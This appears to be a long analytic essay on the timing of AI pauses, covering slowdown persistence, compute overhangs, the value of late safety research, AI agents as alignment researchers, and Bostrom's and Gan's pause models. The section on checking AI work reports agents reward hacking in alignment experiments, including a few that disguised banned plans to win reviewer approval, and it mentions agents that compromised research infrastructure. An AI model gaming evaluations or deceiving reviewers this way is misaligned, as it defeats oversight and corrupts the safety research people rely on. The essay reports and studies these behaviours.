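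How much of an early slowdown lasts depends on why the inputs to AI grow. Better AI earns revenue, attracts investment and talent, generates useful data and speeds up research. A halt interrupts all of this, which is why AI Impacts thinks it's unrealistic to expect AI to catch up fully afterward. But chip makers and researchers also make progress that doesn't depend on this year's frontier models, and halting those models wouldn't stop it.

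### The break-even argument

In 2023, people debated whether speeding up AI, rather than slowing it, has a lasting effect. The AI safety company Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which objected to safety researchers advancing AI capabilities. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later.

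Christiano found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced in 2023 would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year. More impressive AI would speed up investment, chip production, the training of new researchers and the building of products, but these all take time, so they would speed up by less than a year. The world would lose a year early on and get half a year back later. If later years are worth twice as much as early ones, the loss and the gain cancel out. Christiano still guessed that faster progress had been harmful on balance since around GPT-3, though less so than it looked.

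A slowdown has the opposite effect. With persistence p, a one-year slowdown gains the world a year now and loses 1 − p of a year later on. It breaks even when a later year is worth 1/(1 − p) early years, and does harm when a later year is worth more than that. The break-even value is two early years if persistence is one half, and ten if it is 0.9.

In the example with 1,100 safety researchers, suppose a one-year halt today has a persistence of one half. If growth is calendar-driven, the halt adds 1,776 researcher-years instead of 3,761. If growth is capability-driven, the field gains 1,100 researcher-years during the halt but then loses half a year close to the threshold, when about 3,357 people would have been at work. That loss is about 1,680 researcher-years, so the field ends up with about 580 fewer researcher-years than if nobody had slowed AI.

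The table gives the researcher-years that a one-year halt today adds, if developers make up the lost time just before the threshold.

| Persistence | Calendar-driven growth | Half of each | Capability-driven growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3,761 | 2,358 | 1,100 |
| 3/4 | 2,741 | 1,433 | 261 |
| 1/2 | 1,776 | 533 | −578 |
| 1/4 | 863 | −342 | −1,418 |

With capability-driven growth, an early halt adds research only if more than about two thirds of the delay lasts until the threshold. The figure is about one third with an even split.

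The timing of the catch-up also matters, unless growth is entirely calendar-driven. In the capability-driven case, if developers make up half a year as soon as the halt ends, safety research loses only about 550 researcher-years, because the field is still small. The halt then comes out about 550 researcher-years ahead. If developers make up the half year evenly over the five years, the halt comes out about 90 ahead.

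A year-long halt at the threshold delays the crossing by the full year, since developers have no time to catch up before they get there. But it also builds up an overhang. When the halt ended, developers would cross the threshold with an extra year's worth of chips and methods, and AI might improve very fast just as it became dangerous. Counting researcher-years up to the threshold leaves out this risk.

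### How much might developers make up?

Christiano's estimate that half of an early slowdown lasts was a guess. Gan gets a similar figure from a model of a lab whose computing power doubles every six months, whether or not the lab uses it for capabilities research. In the model, four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so the lab's research capacity doubles every year. At full speed, the lab would take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. If it pauses for 12 months at the start and then resumes, it finishes 5.2 months late, so the persistence is about 0.44.

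The lab needs a fixed amount of research to reach the end, once we allow for the help it gets from its own models. An early pause skips the months when it has the fewest chips, and it can later do the same work in less time. Gan's equations give the final delay as

delay = (1/γ) · ln[1 + (e^(γD) − 1) · e^(−γR)]

where D is the length of the pause, R is how long the lab still had to go when it paused, and γ is the growth rate of research capacity. A 12-month pause with nine months to go delays the end by 8.1 months, and one with three months to go delays it by 10.6.

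Gan doesn't apply the formula to a halt five years before the threshold, but it implies that a one-year halt then would delay the threshold by a little over two weeks. Gan's chip growth may be too fast for such a long period, since Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the halt would still delay the threshold by only about six weeks. It would add roughly 390 researcher-years if the safety field grows with calendar time, and subtract about 400 if the field grows with AI capability.

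I would not read six weeks as a forecast, because that figure depends on chip supply growing just as fast through the halt and for five years afterwards.

Gan also considers a pause during which the lab's stock of computing power doesn't grow, and in that case the full 12-month delay lasts. If research capacity grows at half its usual rate during the pause, the 18-month example ends about 8.4 months late. In this model, how much of the delay lasts therefore depends mainly on how much the chip supply grows during the pause.

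*Against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, argues that a pause would hurt the chip supply because it would cut demand for nearly everything that goes into frontier AI, including chips, chip research, data centres and new researchers. These inputs also depend on one another, so developers might need almost as long to work through the overhang as they would have needed to make the same progress without a pause.

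Commenters replied that chip makers have other customers and that companies would keep buying chips to run existing models. One of them estimated that training runs could be effectively 32,000 times larger after a three-year pause. The commenter multiplied a 64-fold gain in chip performance per dollar by another 64-fold gain from better methods, then assumed budgets would double every year for three years. The budget assumption is the weakest part, since investors would have to keep committing more money to training runs that the pause forbids. Another commenter thought that a complete pause on AI research would leave mainly hardware gains, while a cap on only the largest runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem.

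Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. This growth depends partly on the expectation of better models, so a halt would probably slow it. But companies would still need chips to serve paying customers, and they could move those chips to training once the halt ended.

There is little historical evidence for rapid catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The land speed record came closest. It barely rose between 1939 and 1963, at first because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Then a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years without quite returning to the old trend.

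AI Impacts suggests that catch-up is rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. Scientists stopped recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and restarted them under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. Investors and skilled workers may also leave a field that has been stopped once. This evidence is useful but weaker than several hundred graphs make it look, because few technologies have stopped for outside reasons while their most important input kept improving, which is the case that matters for AI.

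Conjecture also argued that Christiano was treating the path of AI research as fixed. In its view, GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew the field towards ever larger general-purpose language models, and a different history could have led to symbolic AI, or to systems that split problems up among small networks. An early slowdown might therefore send research down a slower path, and the delay could even grow. Conjecture admitted that some of the other paths would be worse for safety. The objection also seems weaker now than before GPT-3, because companies have invested so much in the current approach that they would probably return to it after a halt.

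A researcher at AI Impacts described preliminary, unpublished work in the same thread. If progress follows a trend that depends only on the date, it should tend to slow after an unusually large advance. The data on AI and other technologies showed no such slowing, which favours persistence close to one. However, the dataset was small, and the researcher had done no rigorous statistics. The data also covered leaps forward rather than restrictions, and a technology that leaps ahead may behave differently from one that a government holds back while its chips improve.

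### What different limits leave running

Of the ways to slow AI early, a cap on training runs leaves developers the most chips and research to use later, because the chip supply keeps growing and much research can continue on small models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) checked how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various limits on computing power, and concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

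*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, which imply that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about three or four each year. The computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Taken at face value, these rates mean that nearly half of the combined gain comes from better methods.

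That split may be misleading, however, because some methods help much more in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, which underlie today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 6-fold to 28-fold when training computation increased a hundredfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and that changing some statistical assumptions could change the estimates nearly tenfold.

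If the largest gains need large training runs, a cap would slow measured progress while it lasted. But researchers could still use small models to find methods that improve results only in the larger runs allowed after the cap lifts. The cap would then look effective while it was in force, even though little of the slowdown would last until the threshold.

A fixed cap would also weaken over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training computation needed to match an existing capability level falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year. Because this estimate covers only catching up to existing capabilities, it may overstate how fast developers could advance beyond them under a cap.

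Governments could release an overhang gradually by raising the cap in steps. A sudden end to the cap is more worrying, and growing chip stocks make it more likely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause, with one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it secretly resumed work. After two years of chip growth, it would need only 5.7 months, which leaves the other country much less time to respond.

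*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that chips left unused under an international agreement could cause very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Its simplest domestic proposal would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Even then, companies might generate training data beforehand and save it for later, and people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

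Limits on algorithmic research leave chips running too, and how long their effect lasts depends on the kind of idea they delay. Christiano thought the field would quickly make up for a delay to obvious ideas with short lead times, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. But a small circle of users had known about that technique for a few years before it spread, and Conjecture thought this gap had slowed AI considerably. A commenter asked for evidence of the slowdown. The example doesn't settle the matter, because nobody knows how much faster AI would have advanced if the idea had spread sooner.

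Under one rule from the AI Futures Project, companies could use AI for their own AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. In the group's modelling, progress under this rule is faster at low capability levels and slower at high ones than under its proposed limits on how companies use their computing power. A government could therefore adopt the rule early and still get most of the delay near the threshold, when the safety field would be largest if it grows with AI capabilities.

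Limits on chip production probably cause the most lasting delays, because chip plants take so long to build. Epoch AI estimates that a company needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a large data centre, and four to five years to get a new cutting-edge chip plant running. A developer could recover part of a delay in data centre construction by building faster. The AI company xAI, for example, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. If a chip plant starts a year late, the lost time is much harder to recover.

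Fewer chips would also slow the search for better methods, since researchers need computing power for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this effect using OpenAI's own spending forecasts. In its illustrative scenario, slower growth in computing power means that AI able to complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay would be shorter if AI began improving its own software fast enough to make up for the missing chips, which the forecast assumes won't happen.

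A limit on new chip plants also has to start early. If governments stopped construction for a year now, the shortage would appear four or five years later, close to the threshold in the running example. Developers could reduce the shortage by upgrading existing plants, which takes about two years, and chips already in use would keep working. But the remaining delay would come when the safety field was near its largest.

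## Why research close to the threshold may be worth more

The counts so far treat a researcher-year as equally valuable whether someone works it today or just before AI becomes dangerous. Many people who would hold off on a pause until then think the later year is worth far more. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord found it quite plausible that doing research on a specific risk in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later.

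If a researcher-year were worth ten times as much at the threshold as it is now, that difference would matter more than most of the inputs to the researcher-year counts. The example with 1,100 researchers and five years to the threshold shows the effect, assuming the value rises at a steady rate as AI advances. If the safety field grows with calendar time, a one-year halt adds 3,761 researcher-years at either date, but those from an early halt are worth only about as much as 1,310 late ones. If the field grows with AI capability, an early halt adds 1,100 researcher-years, which are worth as much as 110 late ones, compared with 3,357 from a late pause.

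But Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If the value of research rises tenfold over 30 years at a steady rate, it rises only about 1.5-fold over five. In the calendar-driven case, the early halt would then be worth about 3,010 late researcher-years, not far below what the late pause would provide. AI has moved quickly since 2014, so five years may now bring more surprises than that calculation allows for. Nobody has measured the right factor, but it is probably between 1.5 and 10.

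### What is different near the end

Close to the threshold, researchers can experiment on nearly dangerous systems instead of extrapolating from weaker ones. Results from weaker models don't always carry over. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents found a training method that worked extremely well on a small open model but made no statistically significant difference on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. Anthropic tried only one method this way, and others have transferred better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found fixes that still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the originals, though even the larger models were small by commercial standards.

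Some problems are so minor in weak models that nobody builds a test for them. Others may not appear until models are more capable. The anonymous lab researcher who argued for conditional pauses in 2023 considered making an exception for interpretability, since many of its basic puzzles already appear in small models, but decided that it too gains a lot from powerful models.

More capable systems may also be harder to study. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write out their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. A system near the threshold might do neither, so researchers could misread it even though it is the right system to study.

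Priorities should also be clearer near the threshold. Ord used the term nearsightedness for the difficulty of seeing distant threats in detail. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another part of AI mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. That was a serious worry in 2014, when nobody knew what kind of system would lead the field. Researchers now have a much better idea, because large language models have led for several years. Some of Ord's discount on early work therefore no longer applies, and the rest could disappear quickly near the threshold, provided people realise how close they are.

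Developers can also apply safety measures to a model only once it exists. This work may take extra time and computing power or make the model less useful, drawbacks that people in the field call the alignment tax. Bostrom's model of when to pause likewise allows safety research to move at different speeds in different phases.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a small example of this from that summer. The company found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power for such experiments with its Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements. Staff were fixing problems in systems they already had, and supporters of a late pause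 hope for the same on a larger scale.

### What early time is good for

Ord's essay also gives reasons to do some kinds of work early. One is course setting, which means checking whether a field is heading in the right direction and correcting it if it isn't. A field that learns during an early halt that many of its projects are useless can do five better years of work afterwards, but by the threshold it has already used those years. In the running example, safety researchers put in about 10,100 researcher-years before the threshold, so making that work 10% more productive would be worth about 1,010 researcher-years, nearly as much as the 1,100 that an early halt adds directly when growth is capability-driven. But nearsightedness limits the gain, because people can't correct mistakes they can't yet see.

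Self-improvement, in Ord's sense, means lasting gains in what people or organisations can do, such as those from training or better management. A researcher who spends an early halt learning to run large experiments has five years to use that skill, so the halt could improve the field even without enlarging it. Someone who learns the same skill during a late pause can use it only for the rest of the pause and whatever comes after.

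Ord thought growth could have an even larger effect, and suggested that an hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. The researcher-year counts already include growth that continues during a halt, so adding Ord's figure to them would count the same people twice. Ord also expected growth to level off once the most interested people had joined, and warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

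The remaining reason is serial depth. Some work consists of steps that must happen in order, so extra people can't replace time. For example, builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Safety research has serial depth if, for example, researchers must discover a new problem before they can build a test for it, and must have the test before they can compare solutions.

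Having to do research steps in order is often a reason to start the research early, but it isn't clearly a reason to delay AI early. A one-year delay adds one year to the time available for the whole sequence, whether it comes now or at the threshold. If the last steps need a nearly dangerous system, only a late pause gives more time for those steps. An early halt does better only if something learned in the extra year changes the steps that follow, which is the course-setting argument again.

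Serial depth weakens the argument from headcount, though. If many researchers have to wait for someone else's results, a field's output might rise only with the square root of its headcount, so three times as many researchers would produce only about 1.7 times as much. Ord was less certain of serial depth than of the other reasons, and noted that examples from business seemed to involve delays of a couple of years at most.

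### When several problems all need solving

People often assume that each extra year of safety research is worth less than the one before. That may be wrong if a good outcome depends on solving several different problems. Suppose that after a pause of x years, researchers have the following chance of solving one problem:

1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance of solving one problem starts at 50%, and every ten years of pause halve the remaining chance of failure, so the first year of the pause is the most valuable. If researchers must solve four independent problems, their chance of success is the fourth power of the chance for one. It starts at 6% and reaches 32% after ten years, 59% after twenty and 77% after thirty. The first year adds 1.9 percentage points, the eleventh adds 2.9 and the thirty-first adds 1.4, so the value of an extra year rises before it falls.

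These numbers are only an illustration, and they concern the length of a delay more than its date. But the same arithmetic shows why it matters which problem the extra time helps with. If researchers have a 90% chance of solving each of three problems and a 20% chance of solving the fourth, their chance of solving all four is 15%. Adding ten percentage points to their chance on the fourth problem would raise that to 22%, while adding ten to one of the others would raise it only to 16%. A late pause is therefore especially valuable if researchers can study the least solved problem only on nearly dangerous systems, but it has no such advantage if that problem is a slow conceptual one that doesn't depend on any particular system.

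### AI systems as safety researchers

A late pause might also gain from AI systems that do safety research themselves, since they would be more capable by then. How much they would speed up the field depends on how much of the work they can do. Suppose that AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor a, and leaves the rest as slow as before. Work that used to take one year then takes (1 − f) + f/a years, so the total speed rises by a factor of

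1 / ((1 − f) + f/a)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the field moves only 1.8 times as fast, and even if AI did that half instantly, the field would move only twice as fast. If AI does nine tenths of the work ten times as fast, the field moves 5.3 times as fast.

The table applies these factors to a one-year halt in the running example. It gives the work in human researcher-years, so a year of work at 1.8 times normal speed counts as 1.8.

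| Speed-up from AI | Calendar-driven growth: halt today | Calendar-driven growth: halt at threshold | Capability-driven growth: halt today | Capability-driven growth: halt at threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3,761 | 3,761 | 1,100 | 3,357 |
| 1.8 in the last year only | 4,380 | 6,840 | 1,100 | 6,100 |
| 1.8 from now, 5.3 in the last year | 9,430 | 19,790 | 2,000 | 17,670 |

"The last year" here means the last year of AI progress before the threshold, and research during a pause at the threshold gets the same speed-up. If growth is calendar-driven, the two delays add equal amounts of research without AI help, but the late pause adds more with it because all of its extra time is at the higher speed. In the bottom row, the late pause adds about twice as much research as the early halt if growth is calendar-driven, and nearly nine times as much if growth is capability-driven.

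Current evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes mostly from capabilities work. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, *The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates that the share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Staff also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

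Agents' success varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference (running finished models). OpenAI's September report also found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task agents can handle in real research. One benchmark-based estimate has the best models succeeding 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI, which implies about 12 minutes. Some tasks that staff give agents may be impossible, which would make agents look less reliable than they are.

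The hours agents work are a poor guide to how much they speed up research. In October, OpenAI's agents averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If an agent's day were as productive as a person's, output would be nearly seven times what people could produce alone. But the median respondent in a survey of 101 people said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that trade leaves the team's output unchanged, agents make the remaining people only about 1.7 times as productive.

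METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to a similar number. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, so AI assistance alone would give a factor of about 1.7. The agreement may be a coincidence, since METR's figure for the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

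These estimates don't apply directly to safety research, but two experiments in 2026 tested AI agents on alignment problems. The first, published in April, was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people who must one day supervise AI smarter than themselves. The experiment used a scale on which 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one and 1 means it does as well as it could.

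Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The copies' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks they had not worked on and 0.47 on coding tasks. The method that failed on Claude Sonnet 4 came from this experiment. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because a single score measured success.

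In August, Chen and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods, and tested them on a small model for up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general tasks, and kept one test hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method improved the hidden test score.

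For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of the failures. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. Anthropic adds that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

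The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people were paid $150 an hour. The agents also needed little direction. When Chen and colleagues gave some agents a human idea to start from, those agents did no better than agents that chose their own. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

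AI may already be able to do a large share of the safety work on problems with a clear score. That makes an early halt more useful than it would have been in 2023, because researchers would have capable agents to work with during the year. Much of the late pause's advantage then depends on whether later systems can do the safety work that today's agents can't.

### Why AI may help capabilities research more

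In the July post about pausing at human level, Dickens objected that any AI good enough to speed up safety research would also speed up capabilities research, probably by more. Researchers can easily measure whether a model has become better at coding or mathematics, and AI tends to be best at tasks with measurable results. Bowkis and colleagues make the same distinction. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and try again, but a safety researcher often wants to know how a model would behave in situations too dangerous to test.

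If AI made capabilities research 5.3 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times as fast, the last year's worth of AI progress would take about ten weeks. For each step forward in capability, the safety field would do only about a third as much work as it would without AI help. In the running example, the safety work done over that stretch of progress would fall from about 3,009 researcher-years to the equivalent of 1,040. Chen and colleagues have a similar worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train, but some failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, and agents can't test fixes for those nearly as quickly.

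A complete halt to capabilities research removes this problem for as long as the halt lasts. AI would still speed up safety research by a factor of only 1.8, but the systems that safety researchers worried about would stop getting more capable, so it would no longer matter how much faster capabilities research could have gone. If AI does help capabilities research more than safety research, a year-long halt near the threshold therefore becomes more valuable, because little safety work would otherwise get done there.

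A partial halt may not stop an overhang from growing. If governments banned only the largest training runs, AI agents close to the dangerous level could carry on the small-scale research that adds to it, and they might find a great deal in a year. Safety research could also add to the overhang, for example by finding better ways for a weak model to train a strong one.

When a company restricts work on one AI model, computing power can move to others. In August, OpenAI required more secure environments for work on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. One week at one company is limited evidence, but it suggests that a pause should include rules about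 which projects may use the chips and agents.

### Whether people can check the work

The speed-up formula holds only if the AI's work is correct, or at least people notice when it isn't. In the April experiment, one agent skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer to each mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. Another was supposed to get the model to predict whether pieces of code worked, but it ran the code to find out. In August, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but a few tried to disguise a banned plan so that the reviewer would approve it. The researchers caught these cases partly because the agents wrote about what they were doing.

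Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think the harder problem is honest work that is wrong in ways people don't notice. Training rewards AI systems for producing research that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Copies of the same model may also share blind spots. Suppose ten studies conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong if it is false, that chance is at least 10%.

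Researchers in other fields correct mistakes as they build on each other's results. When OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematics in October, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Nobody was harmed in the meantime. But if safety researchers mistakenly conclude that a nearly dangerous system is safe, the error might not be discovered until the developer has deployed the system.

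Careful checking also reduces how much AI speeds up research. When AI does nine tenths of the work ten times as fast, the tenth left to people takes more than half of the total time. If checking the AI's results adds another tenth of the original workload, the overall speed-up falls from 5.3 times to 3.4 times. A late pause could give developers time for checking that they might skip in a race.

More time won't help if people can't judge the work. Future alignment research may rest on arguments that nobody can follow, and it may be easier for an AI system to persuade its reviewers than to be right. AI could possibly help by breaking a hard question into parts that people can judge, but Bowkis and colleagues think existing versions of this method don't deal properly with evidence that shares hidden assumptions. They suggest testing how well AI helps non-experts judge questions that experts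 can already answer, and giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Researchers can do both with today's models. If they wait until a late pause, they could spend much of it learning how to tell good AI-produced research from bad.

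## Two formal models of when to pause

Two papers from 2026 treat the timing of a pause as an optimisation problem, and their conclusions seem opposite. The best time to pause in Bostrom's model is after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it, while in Gan's it is usually the earliest date the model covers. Both models measure safety research by how fast it reduces the risk of catastrophe, and neither includes the number of researchers.

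### Bostrom's basic equation

Bostrom looks for the superintelligence launch date that gives people alive today the longest expected lives. The average person has about 40 years left, which corresponds to a yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, m₁ = 1/1,400, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies. With these numbers, launching today gives people longer expected lives than never launching unless the probability of a bad launch is above 97%.

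Waiting is a third option, because safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. If the risk is p₀ today and research removes a fraction g of it each year, the risk at a launch t years from now is

P(t) = p₀ · e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

r · P > m₀ · (1 − P) − m₁

The left side is the rate at which research removes risk. The right side is roughly the chance per year of dying and so missing a launch that would have gone well. The small m₁ term accounts for the time people live through while waiting.

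If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19%. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% today should want a launch in 9.4 years, and someone who thinks it is 20% should want one in about eight months. If research removes only 1% a year, the best plan is to launch immediately even at 50%, because another year of work would lower the risk by only half a percentage point.

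The best delay also depends on how long a person has left to live. At 50% risk and 10% progress, someone with 60 years left would do best to wait almost 13 years, compared with about four months for someone with ten years left. Bostrom draws the same contrast between the young and healthy and the old or sick.

Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3%, so that a benefit counts for less the later it comes. On its own, this lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, because it greatly reduces the weight of the distant centuries of extra life but not of the danger of dying soon. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, however, discounting shortens the best wait from 9.2 years to 6.7, because people are impatient for the better life to begin.

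### Before and after the system exists

The basic equation assumes that safety research always goes at the same speed. Bostrom's fuller model splits the time before launch in two. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. Progress is fastest at the start of Phase 2, when researchers first have the real system to work on, and slows as they use up the easier ideas. Bostrom runs eight scenarios with these rates:

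| Stage | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year |
|---|---|---:|
| Phase 1 | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2a | Weeks to months | 70% |
| Phase 2b | About a year | 25% |
| Phase 2c | Several years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2d | Indefinite | 2% |

Bostrom picked these rates to illustrate the idea and did not estimate them from data. At these rates, 0.3 years of phase 2a and one year of phase 2b together remove 48% of the risk. Phase 1 research would take about six years to do the same at 10% a year, and nearly thirteen at 5%.

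One of the eight scenarios has a five-year Phase 1 with 10% progress. The table below shows the best launch dates when its rates are used in Bostrom's equations, again with 0.3 years for phase 2a and one year for phase 2b. The columns without a burst keep progress at 10% a year throughout. All figures assume a 3% discount rate, life that is twice as good after a successful launch, and Bostrom's medium level of risk aversion.

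| Risk today | Length of Phase 1 | Launch with burst | Risk at launch | Launch without burst | Risk at launch |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | Fixed at 5 years | 5.3 years | 8% | 5.0 years | 12% |
| 20% | Free to be shorter | 1.3 years | 10% | 1.1 years | 18% |
| 50% | Fixed at 5 years | 6.3 years | 15% | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 50% | Free to be shorter | 4.1 years | 19% | 8.4 years | 21% |

The launch after 1.3 years matches a case Bostrom describes for this scenario, in which the best launch comes 3.7 years before the default.

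At 20% risk, with Phase 1 fixed at five years, the best plan is to pause for about four months to benefit from the burst of safety progress in Phase 2a. Without the burst, the best plan is to launch as soon as AGI is ready. If developers can shorten Phase 1, the best launch date is only about a year away with or without the burst, because the loss from each year of waiting outweighs the benefit of 10% progress.

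At 50% risk, the burst is also the reason to speed up. It lets developers get the first 48% of risk reduction in 1.3 years, so it is better to reach that stage sooner and spend less time on slow research. The launch then comes after about four years. The other 2.8 years could fall in Phase 1 or Phase 2c, since progress is equally fast in both. Without the burst, nobody would want to speed up, and the best plan would be to hold the finished system back for more than three years.

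### The cost of waiting

People die during a delay, and the benefits arrive later. In these scenarios, each year of delay reduces the value of a successful launch by about 5.5%, of which deaths account for 2.5 points and discounting for 3. Discounting therefore reduces the value more than the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites at the start of the paper. Bostrom also tries a version in which ordinary deaths almost stop once AGI is available. The best pause is longer in that version, but not dramatically, partly because the discount rate stays the same.

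Both costs of delay, deaths and discounting, depend only on the launch date. A year of delay in Phase 1 postpones the launch by as much as a year in Phase 2, so these costs can't by themselves favour a late pause over an early slowdown. They limit how much total delay is worthwhile. The preference for delaying late comes entirely from the assumed rates of safety progress.

Those rates don't depend on how many people work on safety. In the example field, headcount grows from 1,100 to 3,357 over five years. If the speed of progress were proportional to headcount, research that removed 10% of the risk a year at the start would remove 27% a year by the end, slightly faster than in phase 2b, even though no one would have built AGI yet. If progress rose only with the square root of headcount, the rate would reach 17%.

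Bostrom's model may also understate the downside of hurrying, because it assumes that the burst of safety progress in phase 2a is equally fast whether AGI arrives today or in five years. If the field grows with calendar time, developers who reached AGI today would enter that phase with only a third as many safety researchers as they would have had five years later.

### Pausing to find out how dangerous the system is

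A pause can also reveal whether the system is safe enough to launch. In a further version of the model, the risk when AGI first becomes available is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and a system with a 40% risk fails 40% of the time.

At the speed of phase 2a, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is therefore to launch early after repeated passes and pause longer after failures. For systems that start out fairly safe, the launch usually comes within a year or two.

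Bostrom acknowledges that tests help only if the people in charge would hold back a system that failed. The assumed test schedule also favors a short pause, because tests become rarer as research slows, going from about nine months apart in phase 2b to eleven years apart in phase 2d. Real researchers could presumably test a system more often than that even when they weren't making it much safer.

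### Criticism of Bostrom's model

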